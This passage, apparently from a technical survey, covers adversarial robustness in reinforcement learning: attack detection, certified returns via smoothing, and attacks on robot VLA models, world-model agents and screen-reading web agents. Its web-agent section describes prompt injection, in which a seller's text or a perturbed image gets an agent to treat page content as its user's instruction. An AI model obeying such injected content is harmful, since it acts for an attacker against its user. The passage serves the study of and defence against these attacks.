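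Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained adversaries to stay close to the normal statistics in CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah. An automatic detector with a 3% false alarm rate caught nearly all standard attacks but few of these. Ten people who watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum also found the standard attacks suspicious, but they accepted the new attacks about as often as unattacked episodes. With so few people and such short videos, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

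Lin and colleagues detected perturbations far too small to see in any single frame, so an attack can be noticed even if each observation looks harmless on its own. But an attack can escape notice even when its observations are far from the truth, if they fit everything the agent has seen before, as SHIFT-I's imaginary drives do. Sun and colleagues note that perturbations that fit the agent's history perfectly are hard to detect without access to the true state.

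More time helps only if the attack leaves some trace. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detector that checks for deviations from the Bellman equation. Under a condition the paper calls information advantage, it detects attacks with high probability and few false alarms as the number of steps grows without limit, even if the adversary attacks only intermittently. This guarantee is of little use when decisions are urgent, such as when a car must detect a pedestrian within a second.

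Consistent false observations also explain why the maximin rule can perform so poorly when nothing is wrong. If a working sensor and a biased one would produce the same readings, no detector can distinguish them from those readings alone, and a rule that protects the agent from the biased sensor must make it just as cautious with the working one. The agent needs other evidence, such as readings from a second sensor that the adversary can't reach or, for the robot in the passage, the wall at the end.

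## Guarantees on actions and guarantees on return

An agent that maintains its return under every known attack may still fail against a new one, as the SA-PPO and ATLA agents did under PA-AD. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget, including untried ones. It gives a lower bound on the agent's worst-case return, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

### Certificates for classifiers

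For a classifier, a certificate guarantees that an image keeps its label under every permitted perturbation. Output bounds like those RADIAL uses in training can provide this guarantee. The label cannot change if the lower bound on its score is above the upper bound on every other label's score. Because these bounds can be loose, an image without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable.

Randomised smoothing works without looking inside the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and takes the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the network gives that label to a share p of the noisy copies. After a perturbation of length B, the share is still at least

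Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

B is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p = 0.95 and B = σ, the share is at least Φ(1.645 − 1) = 0.74, and the label keeps its majority for any perturbation shorter than 1.645σ. Cohen and colleagues proved this for classifiers in 2019, and Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended it to policies in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

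The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image. A perturbation moves the cloud by B without changing its shape, and some of the copies may then fall where the network gives a different label. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart, shows that the worst case is a flat boundary between labels, perpendicular to the direction of movement. The formula gives the share of copies that keep the original label in that case.

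In classification, certificates for individual images together give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a network labels 97% of the test images correctly and each of those labels is certified, its robust accuracy is at least 97%, because an attack on one image doesn't affect the others.

### Certified actions

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of output bound to certify the actions of their SA-DQN agents. Over 50 episodes, they recorded the share of actions that no perturbation of up to 1/255 per pixel could change. One version of SA-DQN computes its training penalty with a PGD search, and the other with bounds from convex relaxation.

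| Game | Version | Certified actions | Clean return | Return under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Bounds | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | PGD | 0% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | Bounds | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway | PGD | 0% | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| BankHeist | Bounds | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| BankHeist | PGD | 0% | 1,245 | 1,006 |
| RoadRunner | Bounds | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,732 |
| RoadRunner | PGD | 0% | 34,032 | 20,402 |

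When every action in an episode is certified, the return is too. The attacked agent takes the same first action as the unattacked one, so it reaches the same second state, takes the same action there, and so on until the episode ends. This holds for the Pong agent trained with bounds.

The argument fails at the first step without a certificate. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for each of 200 steps that it stays upright, and 97% of its actions have certificates, so six do not. If those are the last six steps, its return is at least 194. If one of them is the first step, the certificates guarantee nothing about the return, because a false observation there could make the robot fall at once or stumble into states that it never visited in the clean run, where its actions have no certificates. The 194 certificates still hold for states in the clean run, but the robot may never reach those states.

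A guarantee on return depends on the share of episodes in which every action is certified. If each action independently had a 97% chance of being certified, only 0.2% of 200-step episodes would have every action certified.

A policy with a low certification rate can also earn a high return under attack. In RoadRunner, more than half of the actions had no certificate, yet the return was still 44,678 under a 50-step PGD attack. The PGD-trained Pong agent had no certified actions and still won every point under attack. Its output bounds may be loose, since its training never rewarded tight ones. The attack may also have been too weak, or the actions it changed may not have lowered the return, as in Venkatesh and colleagues' task with the gold and the bombs.

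Zhang and colleagues concluded that most reinforcement learning environments are too complex for a policy's return to be certified the way a classifier's error can be. The following year, two groups found ways to certify returns without certifying every action.

### Certifying the return with noise

Kumar and colleagues' agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation and acts on the result. This needs hardly any extra computation because the agent doesn't take a majority vote over many noisy copies. Kumar and colleagues then treat the whole episode as one input and ask how likely the agent is to reach a given return.

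The classifier's proof does not carry over directly, because the adversary can react to the noise. Suppose the noise in the first observation sends a robot towards a stairwell in half of its episodes. The adversary sees which way the robot moved, so it can use its whole perturbation budget on the second observation in those episodes and save it in the others. The second perturbation then depends on the first noise, so the distribution of the attacked observations is no longer a shifted copy of the original.

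Kumar and colleagues solved this by proving an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They first show that for any randomized adversary, some deterministic adversary does at least as much harm. They then work backwards from the end of the episode. Once everything before the last two steps is fixed, the adversary's perturbations at those steps are an ordinary shift of Gaussian noise, and the worst-case harm depends only on the total length of the shift. The adversary can therefore do as much harm by using the rest of its budget at the earlier step. Repeating this argument moves the entire budget onto one coordinate of the first observation, where the classifier's formula applies.

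The proof shows that no game can be worse than one decided by a single number in the first observation. Such a game is possible, so improving the formula requires an assumption about the environment. The proof does not show that attacking the first observation is the best plan in any real game.

In the formula, p is now the probability that the noisy agent reaches a chosen return when nobody attacks it. The table gives the guaranteed probability under attack.

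| Budget for the whole episode | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 87% | 97% |
| σ | 74% | 91% |
| 2σ | 36% | 63% |
| 3σ | 9% | 25% |

To certify an average return, Kumar and colleagues apply the bound to every possible level of return and combine the results. In CartPole, an agent that balances the pole for all 200 steps in 95% of noisy episodes has a certified average return of at least 0.74 × 200 = 148 at a perturbation budget of σ.

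The estimate of p comes from 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence. This limits the certificate, because even an agent that wins all 10,000 can only be shown to win at least 99.97% of the time. The certificate then guarantees that the agent wins at least half of its games only up to a perturbation budget of about 3.4σ.

In CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. The smoothed agents did far better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. It is hard to design an attack on a smoothed agent because the agent's action depends on a single random draw of noise.

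The method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has 21 points. To perturb 21 rounds as strongly as one, the adversary needs √21 ≈ 4.6 times the budget. At a budget of 4.6σ, an outcome that has a 95% chance without an adversary is guaranteed only a 0.2% chance. Losing one round of Pong hardly affects the next, but the formula must also hold for games in which one perturbation decides all later rewards.

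### Searching the possible episodes

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify both actions and returns. To certify an action, they average the agent's Q estimates over noisy copies of the observation and take the action with the highest average. No perturbation shorter than the following radius can change it:

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest value the network can give and 1 the highest. The values of two actions in the same state often differ by only a small fraction of that range. If q₁ is 0.51 and q₂ is 0.49, the radius is only 0.025σ. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, count how often each action is best across the noisy copies instead of averaging values. If one action is best in 99% of the copies and another in 1%, their radius is 2.33σ.

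To certify the return, Wu and colleagues search through the episodes that an adversary could cause. In each state, they work out which actions a permitted perturbation could induce, follow all of them, and repeat this in the states they lead to. The lowest return on any branch is the certified return. For the walking robot, if every path has six open steps with two possible actions each, there are 64 episodes to check. At RoadRunner's certification rate, 105 of 200 steps would be open, and there would be about 4 × 10³¹ episodes. Pruning and reusing earlier results can reduce the work. The search also requires a deterministic environment, because it assumes that each action leads to one known state.

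Wu and colleagues applied their certification methods to agents trained in nine different ways. In Freeway, some agents' certified return equalled their return under a PGD attack over a wide range of budgets. The certified return is a lower bound on the worst-case return and the return under attack is an upper bound, so when the two are equal, the worst-case return is known exactly. In Pong, using the search, they certified a return above zero only when the noise and the budget were small. Some agents with the same return under attack had very different certified returns.

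Agents tolerate more noise in some games than in others. Freeway agents could still play with σ as high as 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, while most Pong agents needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03. One likely reason is that Freeway agents need little information from the screen. Kaplowitz and colleagues found that an agent could play a short stretch of the game perfectly without seeing the screen.

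### Budgets per step and per episode

Zhang and colleagues reset the perturbation budget at every step, as do Wu and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues set a single budget B for the whole episode, which the adversary can divide as it likes, for example by saving it for the moments when the ball is near the paddle. A perturbation of length ε at each of H steps uses ε√H of that budget.

Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by one brightness level out of 255 is a perturbation of length 84/255 = 0.33. Doing this in all of the roughly 100 frames of one-round Pong uses a budget of 3.3. An agent that wins 95% of its noisy games would need noise with σ = 3.3 to guarantee a 74% chance of winning against that perturbation. Pixel values span a range of only 1, so no policy could detect the ball through that much noise. The perturbation of a single frame, 0.33, is already more than ten times the σ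 that suits Pong, so smoothing cannot cover the perturbations against which Zhang and colleagues certified every Pong action.

A whole-episode budget also allows a smaller constant error per step as the task gets longer. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so a budget of B allows a constant error of only B/190 per step. A certificate for a whole-episode budget therefore suits brief tampering, but a per-step budget is the right one for a sensor that is always slightly wrong.

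Wu and colleagues' second bound on the return applies to agents that add noise to each observation. It converts a per-step budget of ε into a budget of ε√H for an episode of H steps, then bounds a percentile of the return. With ε = 0.1σ and 100 steps, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns with noise alone. With 400 steps, the guarantee falls to the 2nd percentile. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, object that Wu and colleagues' analysis covers only adversaries that do not adapt. But Kumar and colleagues' theorem leads to the same percentile formula for adaptive adversaries, so the bound holds against them too.

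### Smoothed agents under stronger attacks

Adding noise to an agent's observations can make the agent look more robust than it is. Sun, Gao and Weng found that the usual PGD attack works badly on smoothed DQN agents because it computes its gradient on a frame without the noise that the agent will add. Their version adds a sample of noise before computing the gradient. They tested PGD and PA-AD, each with and without this change, on their own smoothed agent, which passes each noisy frame through a denoising network. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, at every step.

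| Game | No attack | PGD | PGD with noise | PA-AD | PA-AD with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Freeway agent would have seemed almost immune if judged by ordinary PGD. For smoothed PPO agents, however, accounting for the noise made no significant difference to the attacks.

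These results are consistent with the certificates, because the overstatement was in the measured returns, and a perturbation of 0.05 on every pixel has a length of 4.2 per frame, far larger than any radius mentioned above. But they weaken the case for smoothing as a practical defence. Sun and colleagues also report that earlier smoothed DQN agents had much lower clean returns than the same agents without smoothing, and did no better under attack. The guarantee that those agents gained from smoothing covered only a small range of perturbations.

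### Certificates for risk-averse returns

Mu and colleagues also certify the average return under a whole-episode budget, but they use a different method. They solve a convex optimisation problem to find the lowest average return among all distributions of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one. Their certified returns in CartPole and Freeway were higher than those from Kumar and colleagues' method. Kumar and colleagues' formula is already the best possible when the probabilities are known exactly, so a valid improvement can only come from how the methods allow for a limited number of test episodes.

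An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore extended this approach to a risk-averse measure of the return G:

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)], with β below 0

A more negative β gives bad episodes more weight. If an agent's return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, its average is 5, but the measure is 1.15 with β = −0.6. For an agent that always earns 5, both are 5. The certificate guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the measure stays above a stated number as long as the combined size of the perturbations over the episode is within the budget. Like Kumar and colleagues' certificate, it applies to an agent that adds Gaussian noise to its observations.

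The derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues prove that this assumption loses no generality when the budget is Euclidean. The same is true when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, since the Euclidean length can never exceed that sum. The experiments use these two kinds of budget, but the paper also states its framework for other norms, and for some of them the assumption does lose generality. For example, if the budget limits the sum of the fourth powers of the changes, an adversary that spreads its perturbation over 200 steps can reach a Euclidean length 3.8 times that of one that perturbs only the first observation.

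In Lunar Lander, the noise had σ = 0.05 and the attack budgets ranged up to 1, or 20σ. At a budget of 1, the distributions of noisy observations with and without an attack barely overlap, so no proof of this kind can guarantee more than the lowest return that the noise could ever produce. The guarantees are probably useful only for budgets up to about 0.2. The paper reports no returns under attack, so we don't know how far the guarantees are from the returns the agents would actually get.

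Li and colleagues' main experimental finding is that training the agent to be risk-averse can raise the certified bounds, even when the bounds are on the ordinary average. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as they lowered β in training from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

A maintenance task in which a machine wears out over ten levels suggests why. Servicing the machine costs 2, and repairing it after it reaches the last level costs 5. The best policy is to service it once wear passes some threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Suppose the machine is at level 8 but the sensor reads 6. An agent with a threshold of 7 would not service it, while one with a threshold of 4 would, despite the error. With the risk parameter at −0.8, the agent serviced the machine so early that the certified bound fell.

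## Robots and software agents built on large pretrained models

Most of the agents above are small networks that learned to play one game or control one simulated robot from scratch. Developers build many newer agents by taking a large model already trained on images and text and adapting it to a task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motions for a robot arm. A world model predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent uses these predictions to plan or train. A computer-using agent receives screenshots and page text and outputs clicks and keystrokes.

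In a vision-language-action model (VLA), an image encoder turns each camera image into a list of vectors, a language model combines these with the instruction, and a final network converts the result into arm motions. Suppose a bumped camera makes a bowl appear 5 cm further right than it is. The encoder may still recognise the bowl, but the arm reaches 5 cm too far to the right and the gripper closes on nothing. The next image shows a closed gripper beside the bowl, a scene that may not occur in the training data. Most VLAs are trained to copy recorded demonstrations, so their training includes little recovery from their own mistakes.

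### Moved cameras, new layouts and reworded instructions

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on these tasks, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Original | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Layout | Wording |
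|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 |

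A new camera position, lighting or background does not change the correct motion, so a model that fails has misread a usable image. A new starting pose or a moved object changes the true state, so the arm has to move differently. None of these changes targets a particular model.

Some of the changes placed the camera up to twice as far from the scene as before. The test moved only the camera that views the table from outside and left the wrist camera's view the same, which probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows.

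A policy can score well on reworded instructions because it hardly uses the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues changed the target named in the instruction to another object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and it tended to fetch the original object. The coin-tossing policy in the three-state example was robust for the same reason.

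Models can also ignore what an image shows. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), π0.5, a successor to π0, still succeeded 93% of the time when the target object was partly or fully hidden. When another object stood in the target's usual place, π0.5 succeeded 22% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 4%. The images in that test were accurate, but the models often reached for the familiar position. The same thing happened on a real arm, where π0.5 completed a pick-and-place task in all ten normal trials but in only one of ten with a different object in the target's place.

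Later models score higher overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reported 84.6% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8% for a model that also predicts future observations, but only 60.9% under camera changes and 58.4% under layout changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness in six recent models, which averaged 58.3% under camera changes. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had the best score on the original tasks, fell to 40.2%.

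Success on unperturbed tasks is a poor guide to robustness. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 perturbations of the images, instructions, joint readings, motor commands and surroundings. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that each succeeded on 95% of the unperturbed tasks averaged 57.4% and 49.7% under perturbation.

The strength of a perturbation also matters. Under mild motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its original success rate, but under strong blur it kept 0.5%. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its original rate at every strength tested, so the two would have looked about equally robust if they had been tested only under mild blur.

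### Worst-case perturbations of robot models

Vision-language-action models are also much less robust to worst-case perturbations than to random ones. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a patch of random pixels covering 5% of each camera image reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO's long tasks from 91% to 80%, while a patch of the same size with optimised pixels reduced it to 9%. On another group of tasks, the random patch did no harm and the optimised one reduced success from 94% to 20%. In *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), perturbations spread thinly over the image, with a budget of 8/255, made models nearly collapse on several groups of tasks.

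Wu and colleagues also removed the patch partway through and measured how often the robot could still finish. To test whether the size of the robot's errors before the removal explained the result, they ran other episodes with accurate images and added random errors of the same size to its actions. The table gives success rates when the perturbation lasted about two seconds and observations were accurate afterward.

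| Earlier perturbation | Long tasks | Shorter tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Action errors of matched size, random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Action errors of matched size, one fixed direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

Action errors of equal size did far less harm when they were random. Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause, but the result fits the performance difference lemma, in which the loss depends on how much each action lowers the expected return in the state where the agent takes it. No object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of time. Some of these episodes might have succeeded with a longer time limit.

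Wu and colleagues trained a second version of the model to act correctly with a patch in view, and it helped much more when it took over early in an attack than when it took over later. On the long tasks, it succeeded 47.4% of the time if it took over after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% after two seconds, compared with 7.7% for the original model. These figures come from 26 episodes, each repeated with three trained versions. They suggest that an attack detector for such a robot has to react within a fraction of a second. The patches existed only in the image data, so the experiment does not show how well a printed patch would work.

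### Several actions from one observation

OpenVLA-OFT sends 20 commands a second, but it plans eight actions from each observation and carries them all out before using a new one. Developers call such a sequence an action chunk, and the number of actions carried out before the next observation is the execution horizon.

Suppose an episode has 200 steps, 1% of observations are corrupted at random, and a corrupted observation makes every action based on it wrong.

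| | One action per observation | Eight actions per observation |
|---|---|---|
| Observations used | 200 | 25 |
| Average number of wrong actions | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong actions from one corrupted observation | 1 | 8 |
| Episodes with no wrong action | 13% | 78% |

If a single wrong action ruins the task, executing actions in chunks is much safer than observing before every action. If the robot can recover from one wrong action but not eight in a row, it fails in 22% of episodes when it uses chunks and almost never when it observes at every step. Observing less often does not hinder an adversary that perturbs every observation. It also prevents the robot from responding to a real change, such as a slipping cup, until the chunk ends. *SilentDrift* (2026) found that longer chunks made a robot model easier to disrupt when an attacker had tampered with its training.

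Executing long chunks of actions nevertheless often raises success rates. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that this is mainly because the policies lack memory. A person demonstrating a task may pause before inserting a part. A policy that sees only the last two frames cannot tell how long it has been pausing, so it may hover indefinitely if it chooses a new action at every step. Committing to several actions at once lets it finish the pause and continue.

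In four simulated tasks, policies that copied human demonstrators did best with a medium execution horizon, the number of actions taken before looking again. When policies copied a scripted demonstrator that used no more history than they could see, a horizon of one action was best or nearly so. Longer memory also favored shorter horizons. On a furniture assembly task with human demonstrations, policies that saw the last 16 or 20 frames did best with a horizon of one or two. On two real-world tasks, extending the memory from two frames to eight reduced the best horizon tested from eight actions to two.

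These experiments did not perturb the observations, but they suggest that a robot with enough memory can look more often without losing performance. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out that looking more often still needs more computation and creates more joins between separately planned chunks. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) offers a compromise, using longer horizons while the arm reaches and shorter ones while it grasps. *DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates several chunks at once, predicts where each would lead, and takes actions from the one whose prediction best matches what the robot then observes.

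Delayed images cause a related problem because the robot acts on an outdated view of the scene. In *LIBERO-VPro*'s trials on the real arm, delaying the outside camera by one planning cycle cut π0.5's successes on the pick-and-place task from ten out of ten to two. π0.5 still succeeded every time on a simpler task, moving an object sideways.

### Errors in the internal state of a world model

Memory also lets an agent carry an error forward. Dreamer, a widely used family of world-model agents, keeps an internal state that summarises what it has seen. At each step it updates this state using the current image and its previous action, then chooses its next action from the updated state. A perturbed image can therefore cause a wrong action immediately and also corrupt the state the agent uses to choose later actions.

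Suppose each false frame adds an error of 1 to the internal state, and 80% of any existing error survives to the next step. If every frame is false, the error builds up toward 5. If every fourth frame is false, it never exceeds 1.7, because the error shrinks during the true frames in between.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Dreamer on 20 simulated tasks, ten with a robot arm (MetaWorld) and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes walking and balancing. Every attack perturbed only the image, but each was designed to disrupt a different quantity inside the agent. The table gives results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust version. The highest possible score is 1, and the scores under attack are averages over perturbation budgets from zero upwards.

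| Target of the perturbation | Robot arm | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Change the action probabilities | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Make the actions more random | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Lower the value estimate | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Move the internal state | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Make the internal state disagree with the model's prediction | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The most damaging attacks reduced R2-Dreamer's clean score by 52% on the arm tasks and 62% on the Control Suite. Across the 80 combinations of agent and task, attacking the value estimate did the most harm in 32, making the actions more random in 28, and each of the two attacks on the internal state in only four.

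The value attack is surprisingly strong, since a similar attack barely harmed two of three robots in the 2020 SA-MDP experiments, and a trained Dreamer agent chooses its actions without using its value estimate. The attack probably works because Dreamer computes both the action and the value estimate from the same internal state, so a perturbation that lowers the estimate also changes the action. If so, the value estimate is a useful target for an attacker even though it may not be the part that fails.

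Perturbations did more harm when they were more frequent or came earlier in an episode. On four Control Suite tasks, R2-Dreamer averaged 0.44 when the value attack perturbed every frame, 0.68 when it perturbed every second frame and 0.89 when it perturbed every fourth. It averaged 0.68 when the first half of an episode was perturbed and 0.74 when the second half was. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to errors that persist in the model's internal state. The robot's physical position could also explain it, since a walker that falls early has to get up again even if the model's internal state is correct.

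Compressing or smoothing the images before they reached the agent recovered some of the lost performance, but much less when the attacker took this step into account. This defense worked worst on a pole-balancing task, probably because smoothing blurs the thin pole the agent has to see.

Some robot models now predict future images as well as actions. *LIBERO-VPro* tested one such model, LingBot-VA, by giving it one real image and then only the images it had predicted. Its success rate fell from 97% to 54% overall, and from 98% to 22% on the long tasks, where prediction errors had the most time to accumulate. These models are also vulnerable to deliberately chosen perturbations, which reduced one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1% in *BadWAM* (2026).

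### Agents that read screens

A web agent may pass a perturbed image through several models before it acts. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested such agents in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. In these agents, a small model called a captioner first describes the pictures on a page. A larger model, GPT-4V or GPT-4o, then reads the captions, the page text and a screenshot, and chooses what to click or type. If the captioner describes a red bicycle as blue, the larger model may reject the right product even though the screenshot shows the true colour.

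Wu and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in which an attacker, such as a seller on a shopping site, tries to make the agent do something specific. The attacker could alter one product picture, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 256. The picture usually filled less than 5% of the screenshot. For agents based on GPT-4o, the results were:

| How the agent processes pictures | Corrupted captions | Tasks where the attacker succeeded |
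|---|---|---|
| Separate captioner, whose weights the attacker knows | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o writes its own captions | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | – | 10% |

With the separate captioner, only about a third of the corrupted captions led to the attacker's goal, so the captioner's error rate alone would greatly overstate how often the attacker succeeded. The 31% may still understate the total harm, because an agent can fail its user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. The tasks also began on the page with the altered picture, which an agent in ordinary use might never visit.

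Extra components that check the agent's work can block an error or make it worse. One version of the agent had an evaluator that reviewed each attempt and could trigger a second one. Another used a value function to choose among several proposed actions. The table gives the attacker's success rate, which was 31% without either component.

| Added component | Only the acting model attacked | Both attacked | Only the added component attacked |
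|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

With 200 tasks, the difference between 31% and 25% is about 12 tasks, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The pattern is still plausible, because a checker given the same false caption will tend to approve the same wrong action. Learned reward models have the same weakness when they score an agent using the same images that misled it.

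Wu and colleagues also tested attacks that added text to a product description, and these succeeded in 40% of tasks with GPT-4o. When such an attack succeeds, the agent reads the page correctly but treats the seller's text as an instruction from its user. The SA-MDP does not describe this failure, because the observation matches the true state.

Some attacks on pictures aimed to give the agent false information, such as a wrong colour or price. Others aimed to put an instruction into the caption, which worked only if the captioner misdescribed the picture and the larger model then followed the instruction.

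The two problems need different remedies. When GPT-4o described each picture itself and replaced any caption that disagreed, the attack on the captioner almost never succeeded. But an attacker who targets GPT-4o's own captions can corrupt 38% of them, and checking a page with many pictures takes many extra model calls. This check would not stop an agent from obeying text that it has read correctly. Telling the model to trust the screenshot and ignore instructions on the page did not help either. The attacker succeeded in 31% of tasks against GPT-4o, compared with 67% against GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that GPT-4o was more robust because OpenAI had trained it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. Both models are now old, so these percentages may not hold for current agents.

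### Larger models, more varied data and reinforcement learning

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from training on more varied data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. The training data contained the same kinds of change as the test, so the result doesn't show that the model would cope with other kinds.

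Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, tested nine models under changes to the robot's hardware and setup. They found that training on visual perturbations did not help with faults that leave the camera images unchanged. Training on ordinary image corruption also did not protect OpenVLA-OFT against an optimised patch. Its recovery rate on the long tasks was 7.7%, the same as with no defence, while training on patched images raised it to between 41% and 49%.

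Fei and colleagues also credit broad training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-fast. Their results are mixed, since π0 succeeded only 15.8% of the time under camera changes and 6.6% with a new starting pose.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports good results on LIBERO-Plus without any training on perturbations and suggests that a strong vision-language model is the reason. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* instead attributes the differences in robustness to how the vision-language model's output enters the policy. Its proposed model's success rate fell by less than two points under changes in lighting, background or sensor noise, but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

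On LIBERO-Plus, RIPT-VLA, which uses reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained robot model, scored 68.4% overall, while OpenVLA-OFT, trained only on demonstrations, scored 69.6%. RIPT-VLA was trained on the ordinary tasks, so this comparison does not show how reinforcement learning with perturbed observations, as in ATLA, would affect robustness.
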